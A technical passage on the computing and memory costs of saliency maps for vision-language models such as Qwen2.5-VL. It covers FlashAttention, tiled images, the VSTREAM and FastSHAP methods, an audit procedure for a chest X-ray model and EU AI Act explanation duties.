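Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, resizes the height and width of an image to multiples of 28 pixels. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), it then cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges neighbouring patches in groups of four. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which gives these figures for a square image:

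| Side of the image | Visual tokens | Attention weights per head | Memory for all layers and heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 144 | 20,736 | 33 MB |
| 672 pixels | 576 | 331,776 | 520 MB |
| 1,344 pixels | 2,304 | 5,308,416 | 8.3 GB |

The last column assumes two bytes per attention weight and excludes the text tokens in the prompt. Quadrupling the image's width and height multiplies the number of image tokens by 16 and the number of attention weights by 256.

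The number of pixels per visual token varies between models. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, whose tokens each cover 32 by 32 pixels. In some older models, the number of tokens doesn't depend on image size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how the original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and always produced the same number of visual tokens. A saliency map for such a model takes the same amount of compute whatever the original resolution, but neither the model nor the map can recover detail lost in resizing.

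### The cost of one run

Most of a language model's arithmetic is done on each token separately, so it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Only the comparison of queries with keys and the mixing of values grow with the square of that number. A rough estimate from the layer sizes of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL is that going from 144 to 2,304 visual tokens raises the language model's arithmetic about 17-fold, with the quadratic part still only about 7% of the total. The attention matrices also grow with the square of the number of tokens, so a method that stores all of them is likely to run out of memory long before the computing time becomes impractical.

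The vision encoder processes more positions than the language model because it works on patches before they are merged. An image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels produces 9,216 patches. To limit computation, 28 of the 32 encoder layers in Qwen2.5-VL restrict attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches, so computation in these layers grows linearly with the number of patches. The other four layers use full attention.

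Running time can fall by much less than the number of visual tokens. *MMTok* (2025), which presents a method for discarding visual tokens, tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the MME benchmark with one A6000 graphics card. Cutting the average number of visual tokens by 90%, from 868 to 87, reduced the total time by 25–38%, from 675 seconds to between 419 and 508 seconds, depending on how the software chose the tokens. The vision encoder still has to process the whole image, and short inputs often leave a graphics card partly idle. In this test, the card's utilisation fell from 77% to between 55% and 66%.

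Total computation grows much faster when the number of runs also rises with resolution. If a user divides the photograph into 50 regions at both sizes, LIME can use 1,000 masks for each, and the total computation grows about 17-fold. If the user instead hides every visual token in turn, the number of runs rises from 144 to 2,304 and each run takes about 17 times as much computation, so the total grows about 270-fold. The same happens with occlusion when the square has a fixed size in pixels. Integrated gradients avoids this increase in runs because its number of steps depends on how the target changes between the baseline and the photograph, not on the number of tokens.

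### Storing attention matrices

Raw attention for one answer token needs only one row of each head's attention matrix. At 2,304 visual tokens, the rows from all layers and heads take up 3.6 MB.

Rollout needs the complete attention matrices, because information may reach the last position through any other position. Keeping them all would take 8.3 GB for the larger image, but rollout can process one layer at a time. After the model computes each layer, the software updates the running product and deletes that layer's matrices. It therefore holds at most the 28 matrices of one layer, about 0.3 GB, plus about 20 MB for the running product. The arithmetic needed to multiply the matrices grows with the cube of the number of tokens, but at 2,304 tokens it adds only about 2% to the arithmetic of the forward pass.

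Gradient-weighted attention can't delete the attention matrices as early, because it needs gradients that are computed only in the backward pass. That pass starts at the last layer, so an ordinary implementation keeps every layer's attention weights until the pass begins. Recomputing each layer's attention when the backward pass reaches it saves memory but adds roughly one more forward pass.

Tracing attention through the vision encoder as well can take more memory than tracing it through the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, the attention matrices from the encoder's four full-attention layers take 10.9 GB for the larger image, while those from the 28 layers with windowed attention take 0.5 GB. If all 32 layers used full attention, the matrices would take 87 GB.

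A long chain of reasoning increases memory use, as a larger image does. With 2,304 visual tokens and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the language model's full attention matrices would take 84 GB. Keeping only the attention from the reasoning to the image takes 18 GB. Averaging these weights within 64 regions, as Kang and colleagues do with object-like regions, reduces the total to 0.5 GB, but the averages no longer show which patch in a region received the attention.

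These limits can determine which images researchers study. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) analysed attention in Qwen2-VL on questions with several images. Because memory was limited, the study capped each image at between 256 and 426 visual tokens, depending on how many images the question had. The higher limit allows a square image of only about 578 pixels a side.

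### Why fast attention code returns no matrix

A graphics card has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its processors. Standard attention code multiplies all queries by all keys, writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, and writes the resulting attention matrix to main memory. These transfers take much of the running time.

*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute the same output without storing the tables. The code loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, calculates their contribution to the output and discards the weights before loading the next block. A softmax normally needs the whole row, so the code keeps a running maximum and sum for each row and corrects the earlier contributions as new blocks arrive. It recalculates the weights in the backward pass. Because the complete table never exists,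 the software cannot return it.

Grad-CAM, input times gradient and TAM can keep the fast code because they use only vectors and their gradients. For raw attention and rollout, Li and colleagues had to rewrite the attention function in PyTorch. One can compute raw attention with fewer computing resources by saving the last position's query and the keys, then calculating the single row of weights separately.

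Li and colleagues also had to switch off the key-value cache for AttnLRP, because the method passes relevance back through the keys and values. Generative models normally cache these for earlier positions, so that each new token requires calculations for only one position. Switching the cache off adds little computation for a single teacher-forced pass over a finished answer, but updating a map after every word requires processing the whole sequence again each time.

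Switching to the slower attention code sometimes adds little time. *VisConf* (2026), which uses attention to choose among several candidate answers, measured the difference on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by replaying stored answers to 120 prompts, so that both versions processed the same tokens. Recording the attention took a median of 0.99 times as long as FlashAttention with 8 candidates per prompt, 1.01 times as long with 16, and 1.18 times as long with 32. These results are for one small model, and the slowdown would probably be larger for images with many more tokens.

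### Images cut into tiles

Some models handle large images by cutting them into tiles. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses a vision encoder that accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) lists the model's largest formats as 672 by 672, 336 by 1,344 and 1,344 by 336 pixels, each of which fills four tiles. The model also receives a thumbnail, a copy of the whole image shrunk to one tile. Each tile gives 24 by 24 visual tokens, so four tiles and a thumbnail give 2,880. Qwen2.5-VL uses only 576 tokens for a 672 by 672 image.

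Each pixel in a tiled image contributes to two visual tokens, one from its tile and one from the thumbnail. A thumbnail token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the original image, the same area as four tile tokens, so the software has to merge the two sets of scores to draw a map. Suppose the thumbnail token over the left dog's head scores 0.4 and the four tile tokens score 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 0.7. Dividing the thumbnail's score equally among the tile tokens gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps the total at 0.7. Copying the whole 0.4 to each tile token gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the total to 1.9 because it counts the thumbnail's score four times.

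It is better to merge the original scores of the tile map and the thumbnail map than to rescale each map separately before adding them, because rescaling makes the maximum of each equally bright even if one contributed almost nothing. Reporting the thumbnail's share of the total is also useful. If the model read a street sign, a high thumbnail share would be surprising, since the letters may be illegible in the thumbnail.

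*Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings* handles the same problem in InternVL2, which also divides images, by treating the tokens from all the pieces as one image and calculating their attention together. This works for measuring the total attention an image receives, but a map also requires the correct position of each token.

Masking must remove an object from both the tiles and the thumbnail. Blacking out the left dog before the model prepares the image does this. A method that blocks attention to visual tokens must block the dog's tokens in both places. If it blocks only those in the tiles, the model can still count the dog from the thumbnail, and the dog would get a score close to zero even though the answer depends on it.

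The encoder processes each tile separately, so if a tile boundary runs through a dog, the language model has to combine the two halves. An attention trace through the encoder should therefore treat each tile as a separate image.

### Measured times

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the computing resources needed by TAM and ERCR, the paper's extension of TAM. TAM processes each visual token separately, so its map can break up differently depending on where the token boundaries fall. ERCR makes maps of the same word with the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, resizes them to match and averages them. Like TAM, but with a different weighting, it then estimates a pattern from the maps of earlier words and subtracts it.

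Both methods were timed on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, with one 80 GB A100 GPU and photographs from the COCO Caption dataset.

| Version | Forward passes | Trillion operations | Memory | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 1 | 3.53 | 6.79 GB | 1.61 |
| ERCR, new subtraction only | 1 | 3.53 | 6.79 GB | 1.54 |
| ERCR, three image sizes only | 3 | 6.51 | 6.96 GB | 1.76 |
| ERCR, complete | 3 | 6.51 | 6.96 GB | 1.93 |

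Three passes take 1.84 times as many operations as one, rather than three times as many, because two of the images are smaller. Their areas are 25% and 56% of the original, so the three images together have 1.81 times as many pixels. The time rises by only 20%, partly because the model generates the caption just once, from the full-size image.

The extra passes helped moderately. On a plausibility score that rewards maps for covering the named object and staying dark for words such as "the", TAM scored 39.1, the new subtraction alone 41.8 and the complete ERCR method 44.5. ERCR also did better on a deletion test, where hiding the 10% of the image ranked most important lowered the word's log-probability by 1.21, compared with 0.94 for TAM. The deletion test didn't separate the effect of the three image sizes from that of the subtraction.

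Few studies time gradient and masking methods side by side on a VLM. Huang and Chan (2026) timed both on text-only language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They applied the methods to two models' classifications of film reviews, using one RTX 6000 Ada graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The times are in seconds per review.

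| Method (text only) | Llama-3.1, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, weights attention by gradients. ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, and Value Zeroing sets token vectors to zero and measures the effect.

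The methods rank in the same order by running time as by number of passes. Integrated gradients took 10 to 11 times as long as input × gradient, rather than 16, because the software ran the steps in batches of eight. Value Zeroing took about 150 times as long as reading the attention. The ratios are more useful than the times in seconds, because a VLM also runs a vision encoder and may receive far more tokens than a film review contains.

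Neither study timed the same map at several image sizes, so users with high-resolution images should run their own test. *When Do Fewer Visual Tokens Accelerate Multimodal Inference?* (2026) has a timing procedure worth copying. It starts with 20 warm-up runs, repeats each measurement five times in random order, and times image preparation, the vision encoder and the language model.

### Cheaper maps and what they can miss

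The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer regions. If a user divides a scanned invoice of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels into 16 squares, hiding them one at a time takes 17 runs. But each square measures 336 by 336 pixels, so a footnote that changes the total gets the same score as everything else in its square. The map may show that the bottom left corner matters without showing that the footnote does. Using smaller regions only where the page has text would help, as in the LIME experiments on scanned documents.

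Coarse-to-fine masking spends most of its runs on the promising parts of the image. The invoice gives Qwen2.5-VL a grid of 48 by 48 visual tokens. The user can proceed in three stages:

1. Hide each of 16 blocks of 12 by 12 tokens and keep the four with the largest effects.
2. Divide each of these into 16 blocks of 3 by 3 tokens, hide each one, and keep the eight with the largest effects.
3. Hide each of the nine tokens in these blocks.

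This takes 16 + 64 + 72 = 152 masked runs instead of 2,304. Stopping after the second stage takes 80 runs and is often sensible, because hiding a single token may change the output too little to measure. The image stays at full resolution, so the footnote remains legible until the user hides it.

However, the second stage cannot correct a mistake made in the first. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the image has two dogs in different blocks, hiding either one barely changes the answer, so both blocks may be dropped before the second stage. A block can also be dropped if it contains evidence both for and against the answer. Hiding random combinations of the 16 blocks and fitting a linear model, as LIME does, would detect the two dogs. The user could then examine one dog's block in detail while keeping the other dog hidden. There is a similar risk in FIxLIP when it preselects parts by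 their individual scores.

Batching runs several masked images at the same time. It makes better use of the graphics card but needs more memory, and the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Batching itself doesn't hide any part of the image, though rounding can differ slightly between batch sizes. If the effects are as small as 0.01, it helps to include the unmasked image in several batches and check how much its score varies.

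A method that masks image regions by blocking attention in the language model can run the vision encoder once and reuse the visual tokens for every mask. This saves a lot of computation on large images, but neighbouring tokens may still contain information about the masked region.

Reducing the resolution saves the most per run but changes what the model receives. When the invoice shrinks from 1,344 to 336 pixels a side, 16-pixel-tall letters become 4 pixels tall, and the model probably can't read them. A map of the small image can't show that the model used the footnote in the large one. Discarding visual tokens after the encoder has a related problem, because the map has no scores for tokens the language model never received.

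Larger images can change the model's behaviour too. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) examined attention maps for images where padding or other changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It argues that the additional tokens spread attention more thinly, leaving less for the relevant region. Faithful maps of the same photograph at two sizes may therefore differ because the model processed each size differently.

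Resolution also complicates comparisons between models. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with better TAM maps aligns image and text better, and they show examples in which Qwen2-VL looks better than LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. But they gave Qwen2-VL the images at their original size, LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels a side and InternVL2.5 at 448, so some of the difference may come from resolution.

Before relying on a saliency map of a smaller image, one can compare the log-probability of the model's original answer given the smaller and larger images, which takes two forward passes. If the answer is much less likely at the lower resolution, the smaller image has lost evidence that the model used, and the map has to be computed on the larger one.

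## Choosing a method for live use and for an audit

A person following a model's reasoning on screen needs each heat map within seconds, while an auditor can let a computer run overnight. If a model writes 40 tokens a second and each reasoning step is about 40 tokens long, the software must explain each step in about one second to keep up. If a forward pass takes half a second, hiding 50 regions one at a time takes 25 seconds, and the maps fall further behind with every step.

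### Testing a robot's camera image directly

Some early evidence on live use comes from *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024), which studies models that turn a camera image and an instruction, such as putting a carrot on a plate, into robot arm movements. Irrelevant objects on the table can make these models fail. The paper's system, BYOVLA, uses GPT-4o to identify irrelevant objects, then blurs each one in turn and measures how much the planned movement changes. If the average change is at least 2 millimetres, an inpainting program removes the object from the image before the image goes to the model.

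Hancock and colleagues report that this raised success rates by 20–40% compared with the unmodified models. On Octo, the smaller of their two models, they tried replacing the blur test with a form of Grad-CAM that combined attention weights and gradients from one middle layer, but the blur test worked better. In one example, Grad-CAM missed most of the distracting objects and the robot failed to move the carrot.

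This was one form of Grad-CAM at one layer of one model, so the result is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. The blur test also had an advantage, because it measured the change in movement that the system was trying to prevent. But it was slow. Outlining, testing and removing the objects took about two seconds, enough time for Octo to run 26 times, and the request to GPT-4o added less than three seconds on average. Hancock and colleagues usually ran the test only once, at the start of a task, because repeating it at every step brought no further benefit in their experiments. But only the arm and the carrot moved on their table, whereas a car in traffic would need a new test for every scene.

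### Learning the scores in advance with FastSHAP

Another solution is to do the slow measurements beforehand and train a small model to predict their results. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network, called the explainer, to produce SHAP values for a new input in a single forward pass. The training doesn't require any correct SHAP values. The software repeatedly draws an input, a class and a set $S$ of visible parts, with the same weights as KernelSHAP, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

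$$\left( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S} \hat{\phi}_j \right)^2$$

where $\hat{\phi}_j$ is the explainer's value for part $j$. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for every input, while FastSHAP learns one solution for all of them.

The explainer's values may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP divides the difference equally among the parts. In the earlier example with the image and the text as two players, the correct values were 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to 0.80. If the explainer predicted 0.20 and 0.50, each would get another 0.05 and both would be correct. If it predicted 0.30 and 0.40, the correction would give 0.35 and 0.45, which are wrong even though they also add up to 0.80.

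On three datasets of news articles, census records and company finances, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) presents another way to train an explainer and found that both this method and FastSHAP were much more accurate than running KernelSHAP on each input.

FastSHAP is hard to apply to a generative VLM because its explainer produces a separate set of values for every class. This is manageable for a classifier with ten classes, but a VLM's output tokens are selected from a vocabulary of many thousands, and each selection also depends on the text generated so far.

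### Streaming maps with VSTREAM

VSTREAM, which Kang and colleagues released in April 2026, avoids this problem by predicting from the VLM's own attention weights. It aims to predict the effect defined earlier, which is the drop in a reasoning step's log-probability when the model can't attend to a region.

The software first groups the visual tokens into regions using DINOv3. For each step $S$ and region $k$, it then takes the average attention of every head from the words in the step to the visual tokens in the region. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, this gives 1,152 numbers per region, one for each head. The region's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

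$$\hat{\Delta}_k(S) = \sum_h w_h \, f_{h,k}$$

Here $f_{h,k}$ is the average attention of head $h$ to region $k$, and $w_h$ is a weight learned in training.

Suppose there are only two heads, with average attention weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on the left dog and 0.01 and 0.05 on the lawn. Raw attention ranks the lawn higher, with an average of 0.03 against 0.015. If training gives the first head a learned weight of 50 and the second a weight of 1, the dog ranks higher, with a score of 1.01 against 0.55.

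To learn the weights, Kang and colleagues hid 32 random sets of regions in each training example and measured how much the log-probability fell. They then adjusted the weights so that the predicted drops correlated as closely as possible with the measured ones. Correlation ignores scale, so the scores rank the regions but don't estimate how far the log-probability would fall. According to the paper's introduction, training on 2,000 examples takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The limitations section gives 2–4 hours for only 500 examples, so training may take longer than the introduction suggests.

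While the VLM generates one step, a background process calculates the map for the previous step. This short delay is fine for a reader, but the map comes too late to stop a bad step during generation.

The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on questions about mathematics, science, documents, code and everyday photographs.

| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Drop in log-probability, top five regions hidden | Seconds per 10 tokens |
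|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Raw attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM and AttnLRP are practically equal in correlation, but VSTREAM is about 108 times as fast. Kang and colleagues count a method as real-time if it can process 10 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. AttnLRP processes about 4 tokens a second and VSTREAM more than 400.

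The random scores have a correlation of 0.31 when it should be close to zero, which is a reason for caution. Region size is the likely explanation. For the other methods, Kang and colleagues scored each region by adding up the scores of its tokens, so large regions tend to score high even on a random map. Hiding a large region also tends to have a larger effect. Ranking the regions by area alone would have been a useful comparison. Raw attention, at 0.40, is only slightly better than random.

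The appendix compares VSTREAM with direct removal. Averaged over four VLMs, direct removal had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, and VSTREAM had 0.70. Direct removal would have scored 1 if the test had measured the same removals, so the test probably hid several regions together, and separate scores for each region can't predict that combined effect perfectly. VSTREAM's correlation is therefore close to the best one could expect from this kind of map.

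The other methods may be faster or better than the table suggests. The appendix describes TAM as attention multiplied by the length of the value vectors, which is not how Li and colleagues define it. The appendix also includes LibraGrad, a gradient method that took 12 milliseconds per token, or more than 80 tokens a second, and had a correlation of 0.66. A gradient method can therefore also be fast enough for live use.

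### When a live map is least reliable

VSTREAM's weights depend on the material it was trained on. When Kang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same type of question, correlations were between 0.70 and 0.74. Training on mathematics and testing on documents gave 0.54, and the reverse gave 0.53. Training on a mixture of all five types restored the average to 0.72. The mixed version also reached 0.67 on radiology questions without further training, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP. However, every VLM needs its own weights because the same head functions differently in different models.

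A more serious problem is that Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples that the VLM had answered correctly. When the VLM was heading for a wrong answer, VSTREAM's predictions started to diverge from the measured effects after about 20% of the reasoning. Users mostly want a map when they suspect a mistake, and VSTREAM's maps are least accurate in those cases.

Kang and colleagues suggest using the maps as an early warning, because the important regions changed more erratically from step to step when reasoning failed. A measure of this variation averaged 25.4 for failures and 13.7 for successes on Qwen3-VL, but the standard deviations were 26.1 and 12.0, so the two groups overlapped heavily. After 30% of the reasoning, the measure predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the variation may come from VSTREAM's own errors, since its predictions get worse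 in the same cases.

The paper is inconsistent about how concentrated the maps are when the model hallucinates. On POPE, they were slightly more concentrated when the model reported an object that wasn't there (0.228 on average) than when it answered correctly (0.209). But the paper's discussion of failures describes the maps for hallucinated text as often diffuse. Neither pattern is strong enough to flag a single answer as hallucinated.

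Small print is another weak point. DINOv3 receives the image resized to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. On an invoice of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, each patch covers 96 by 96 pixels of the original, so a footnote will usually share a region with whatever is next to it. When the picture contains several identical objects, such as apples the model is counting, the map also tends to highlight all of them and doesn't show which one the model is currently counting.

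For a system that handles many similar images on an open-weight model, VSTREAM is the best documented choice for live maps. It makes sense to save the model's output and later check a sample of the maps by hiding image regions directly, with extra checks on answers that turned out to be wrong. Training VSTREAM is not worthwhile if only a few maps are needed.

### A procedure for an audit

An auditor usually has a specific question about a model. Suppose a hospital uses a VLM to answer "Is there a collapsed lung?" about chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. The hospital wants to know whether the drain causes the model to output "yes".

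1. Write down the question, the target score and the sample before making any maps. The target here could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The sample could be 200 X-rays, with 50 for each combination of collapsed or healthy lung and drain or no drain.
2. Choose two methods from different families, such as hiding one region at a time and gradient-weighted attention. Use the same target and the same regions for both.
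3. Test both methods on the whole sample by randomising weights and by deletion and insertion. Drop a method that does no better than random maps.
4. Repeat every step that involves chance with new seeds, including random masks, inpainting and sampled answers. A gradient map normally comes out the same each time, so shift the image by a few pixels to see whether the map is stable.
5. Edit the regions that the maps point to and check whether the answer changes.
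6. Record every setting, and publish the unclear and contradictory maps along with the clear ones.

Equal groups of 50 are good for comparing X-rays with and without drains, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in the hospital. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of the hospital's patients. If the model relied on something irrelevant in 20 out of 200 random cases, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. If the auditor found no such case among the 200, a rate of up to about 1.5% would still be plausible.

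The two methods will often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same number and divide the input in the same way. The next step is to compare the blank input and the way each method treats missing parts, and the last is to estimate the sampling error by running each method with more samples. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

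Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same error. If both divide the X-ray into regions that combine the drain with the edge of the lung, neither method can separate the drain's effect from that of the lung edge.

The auditor can find out whether the model relies on the drain by editing the images. An inpainting program removes the drain from the 50 X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain. The lung is still collapsed, so the correct answer is still "yes". As a control, the program also repaints an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in each original image. If the answer changes to "no" in 20 cases without the drain and in 2 cases with the control edit, the model needed the drain for a large share of its correct answers. Adding drains to X-rays of healthy lungs would test whether a drain alone can produce a "yes". A radiologist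 should check the edited images, because the program may also have altered the edge of the lung.

This test needs no heat map. An auditor who already suspects a particular object should start with this test and use maps to look for causes nobody has thought of.

### What the audit costs

The table assumes half a second for each forward or backward pass, 200 images and no batching.

| Task | Passes | Time |
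|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 400 | 3 minutes |
| Hiding 50 regions one at a time | 10,200 | 85 minutes |
| LIME with 1,000 masks | 200,000 | 28 hours |
| LIME with three seeds | 600,000 | 83 hours |
| Deletion and insertion, one random map for each real map | 64,000 | 9 hours |
| Deletion and insertion, 99 random maps for each real map | 3,200,000 | 18.5 days |
| Removing the drain and a control area from 50 images | 100 | Under a minute |

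The deletion and insertion rows cover two methods, two fills and 20 steps for each curve. Testing the maps can take much longer than making them. One random map for each real map is enough to compare two methods' average scores over 200 images, because chance differences largely cancel out. An auditor can reserve the test with 99 random maps for the few images in the final report. That test takes 8,000 passes, or a little over an hour, for each image and method.

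Given these running times, hiding regions one at a time is a reasonable first choice, and the auditor can then run LIME on a small subset. At an assumed half-second per pass, twenty images with 1,000 masks each take less than three hours. The LIME results will show whether the faster method missed regions that are each enough to support the answer, such as two dogs in an image when the question is "Is there a dog?". The auditor should time a few passes on the actual images before choosing the sample size.

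### What to record

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, which describes the checks for disagreement, also includes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. They present it as a proposal, not an established standard. The right-hand column shows what the entries might look like for the hospital's first method, which hides one region at a time.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Model version, prompt and image size; logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" |
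| Input parts and display | 50 regions; positive and negative scores; one colour scale for all images |
| Blank input | Inpainting, repeated with the region's mean colour |
| Meaning of a missing part | One region replaced, everything else visible |
| Path or sampling method | Every region hidden once, no sampling |
| Mathematical properties | The scores need not add up to the total change |
| Budget, seeds and uncertainty | 51 passes per image; three inpainting seeds; spread between them |
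| Sanity checks | Change in the map after randomising the weights |
| Faithfulness or stability | Insertion minus deletion, next to random maps |
| Known weaknesses | Regions with overlapping evidence can all score close to zero |

Display settings are easy to forget. Unless the heatmaps share a colour scale, an X-ray on which no region affected the model's answer can look as colourful as one on which the drain determined it.

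The checklist covers predictive models in general, and the survey treats attribution for large language models as an open problem. For a VLM, an auditor should also record the sampling settings, how the model resized the image or cut it into tiles, whether the scores used teacher forcing, and the full generated answer, which is needed to reproduce teacher-forced scores.

### When the provider exposes only text

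Masking methods still work on a closed model if its interface returns token probabilities. If it returns only text, the auditor can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times.

Suppose the model answers "yes" 18 times out of 20 for the original X-ray and 11 times out of 20 with one region hidden. The estimated drop is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, but with so few answers the true drop could be from about 0.10 to 0.60. Asking 20 times for each of 50 regions and for the original takes 1,020 calls per image, or 204,000 for 200 images. Editing a few objects is more practical, since five objects and the original take only 120 calls per image.

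Counting works for short answers, but two descriptions of a scene are rarely identical. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, therefore compare the meaning of descriptions, with a method called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS). GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, a segmentation model finds their outlines, and an image editor removes one object at a time. The model under test then describes the original and each edited photograph five times. A separate language model turns every description into a vector, and the score of object $o$ is

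$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos(e_j, e'_k)$$

where $e_j$ is the vector of description $j$ of the original, $e'_k$ is the vector of description $k$ of the edited photograph, and $N$ is 5. The score is high if removing the object changes what the model writes.

Descriptions of the same photograph also vary, so the score is above zero even for an object that has no effect. If two sets of descriptions of the unedited photograph have an average similarity of 0.90, the score expected without any edit is 0.10, and a score of 0.12 is only 0.02 higher. An auditor should measure this baseline for each photograph.

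Wen and colleagues applied CSS to 19 open and closed models, using 307 photographs and 1,306 edited versions. They also collected more than 16,000 descriptions from 227 people. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of the photographs, while the models agreed with people in 57–65%. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on large and central objects, and less on whether a person was present. In one photograph, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions the most, but none of the 19 models ranked the rod first. These comparisons show how far the models' priorities differ from people's, but they don't test whether CSS measures the models correctly.

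CSS can miss important influences. The models sometimes inferred the missing object from its surroundings, or described it as if it were still there, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the object in the original. Wen and colleagues also left out backgrounds and anything that covered more than 30% of the image, so the method would not reveal that a model recognises wolves by the snow around them. It also suits descriptions better than precise questions, because "two dogs on a lawn" and "a dog on a lawn" have similar vectors despite the different count.

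The study also compared CSS with raw attention, Grad-CAM and a related method on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and their average rank correlations with CSS were all negative, from −0.24 to −0.34. Wen and colleagues see this as a limit of methods that only observe the model's internals. But they combined the maps for all the words in a description by taking the highest value at each location, then scored each object by the highest value inside it. A single bright spot for a word such as "the" could therefore decide an object's score. Large objects are also more likely to contain a bright spot by chance and tend to have higher CSS, so even random maps should correlate slightly positively with CSS. The study doesn't explain why the correlations were negative, and they may reflect how it combined the maps more than the maps themselves.

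A provider can also change a model without notice. Sending the unedited images again at the end of the audit shows whether the answers have changed. Asking the model which part of the image it used cannot replace these tests, because its reply may not match what the first answer depended on.

### Explanation duties under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output.

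Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk duties start on different dates for different types of system, so an audit plan should use the dates in the current text of the Act, including the 2026 amendments.

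Neither article mentions heat maps or any other attribution method. A map could help a system meet Article 13 if the instructions state which output it explains, how well it did in faithfulness tests and when it fails. An untested map could hinder compliance by leading users to misinterpret the output.

A heat map alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. Suppose a bank uses a VLM to read scanned payslips and then refuses a loan. A map that highlights the salary shows the applicant which part of the page affected the model's reading, but not whether an employee reviewed the result, what income the bank required or what else counted against the application.
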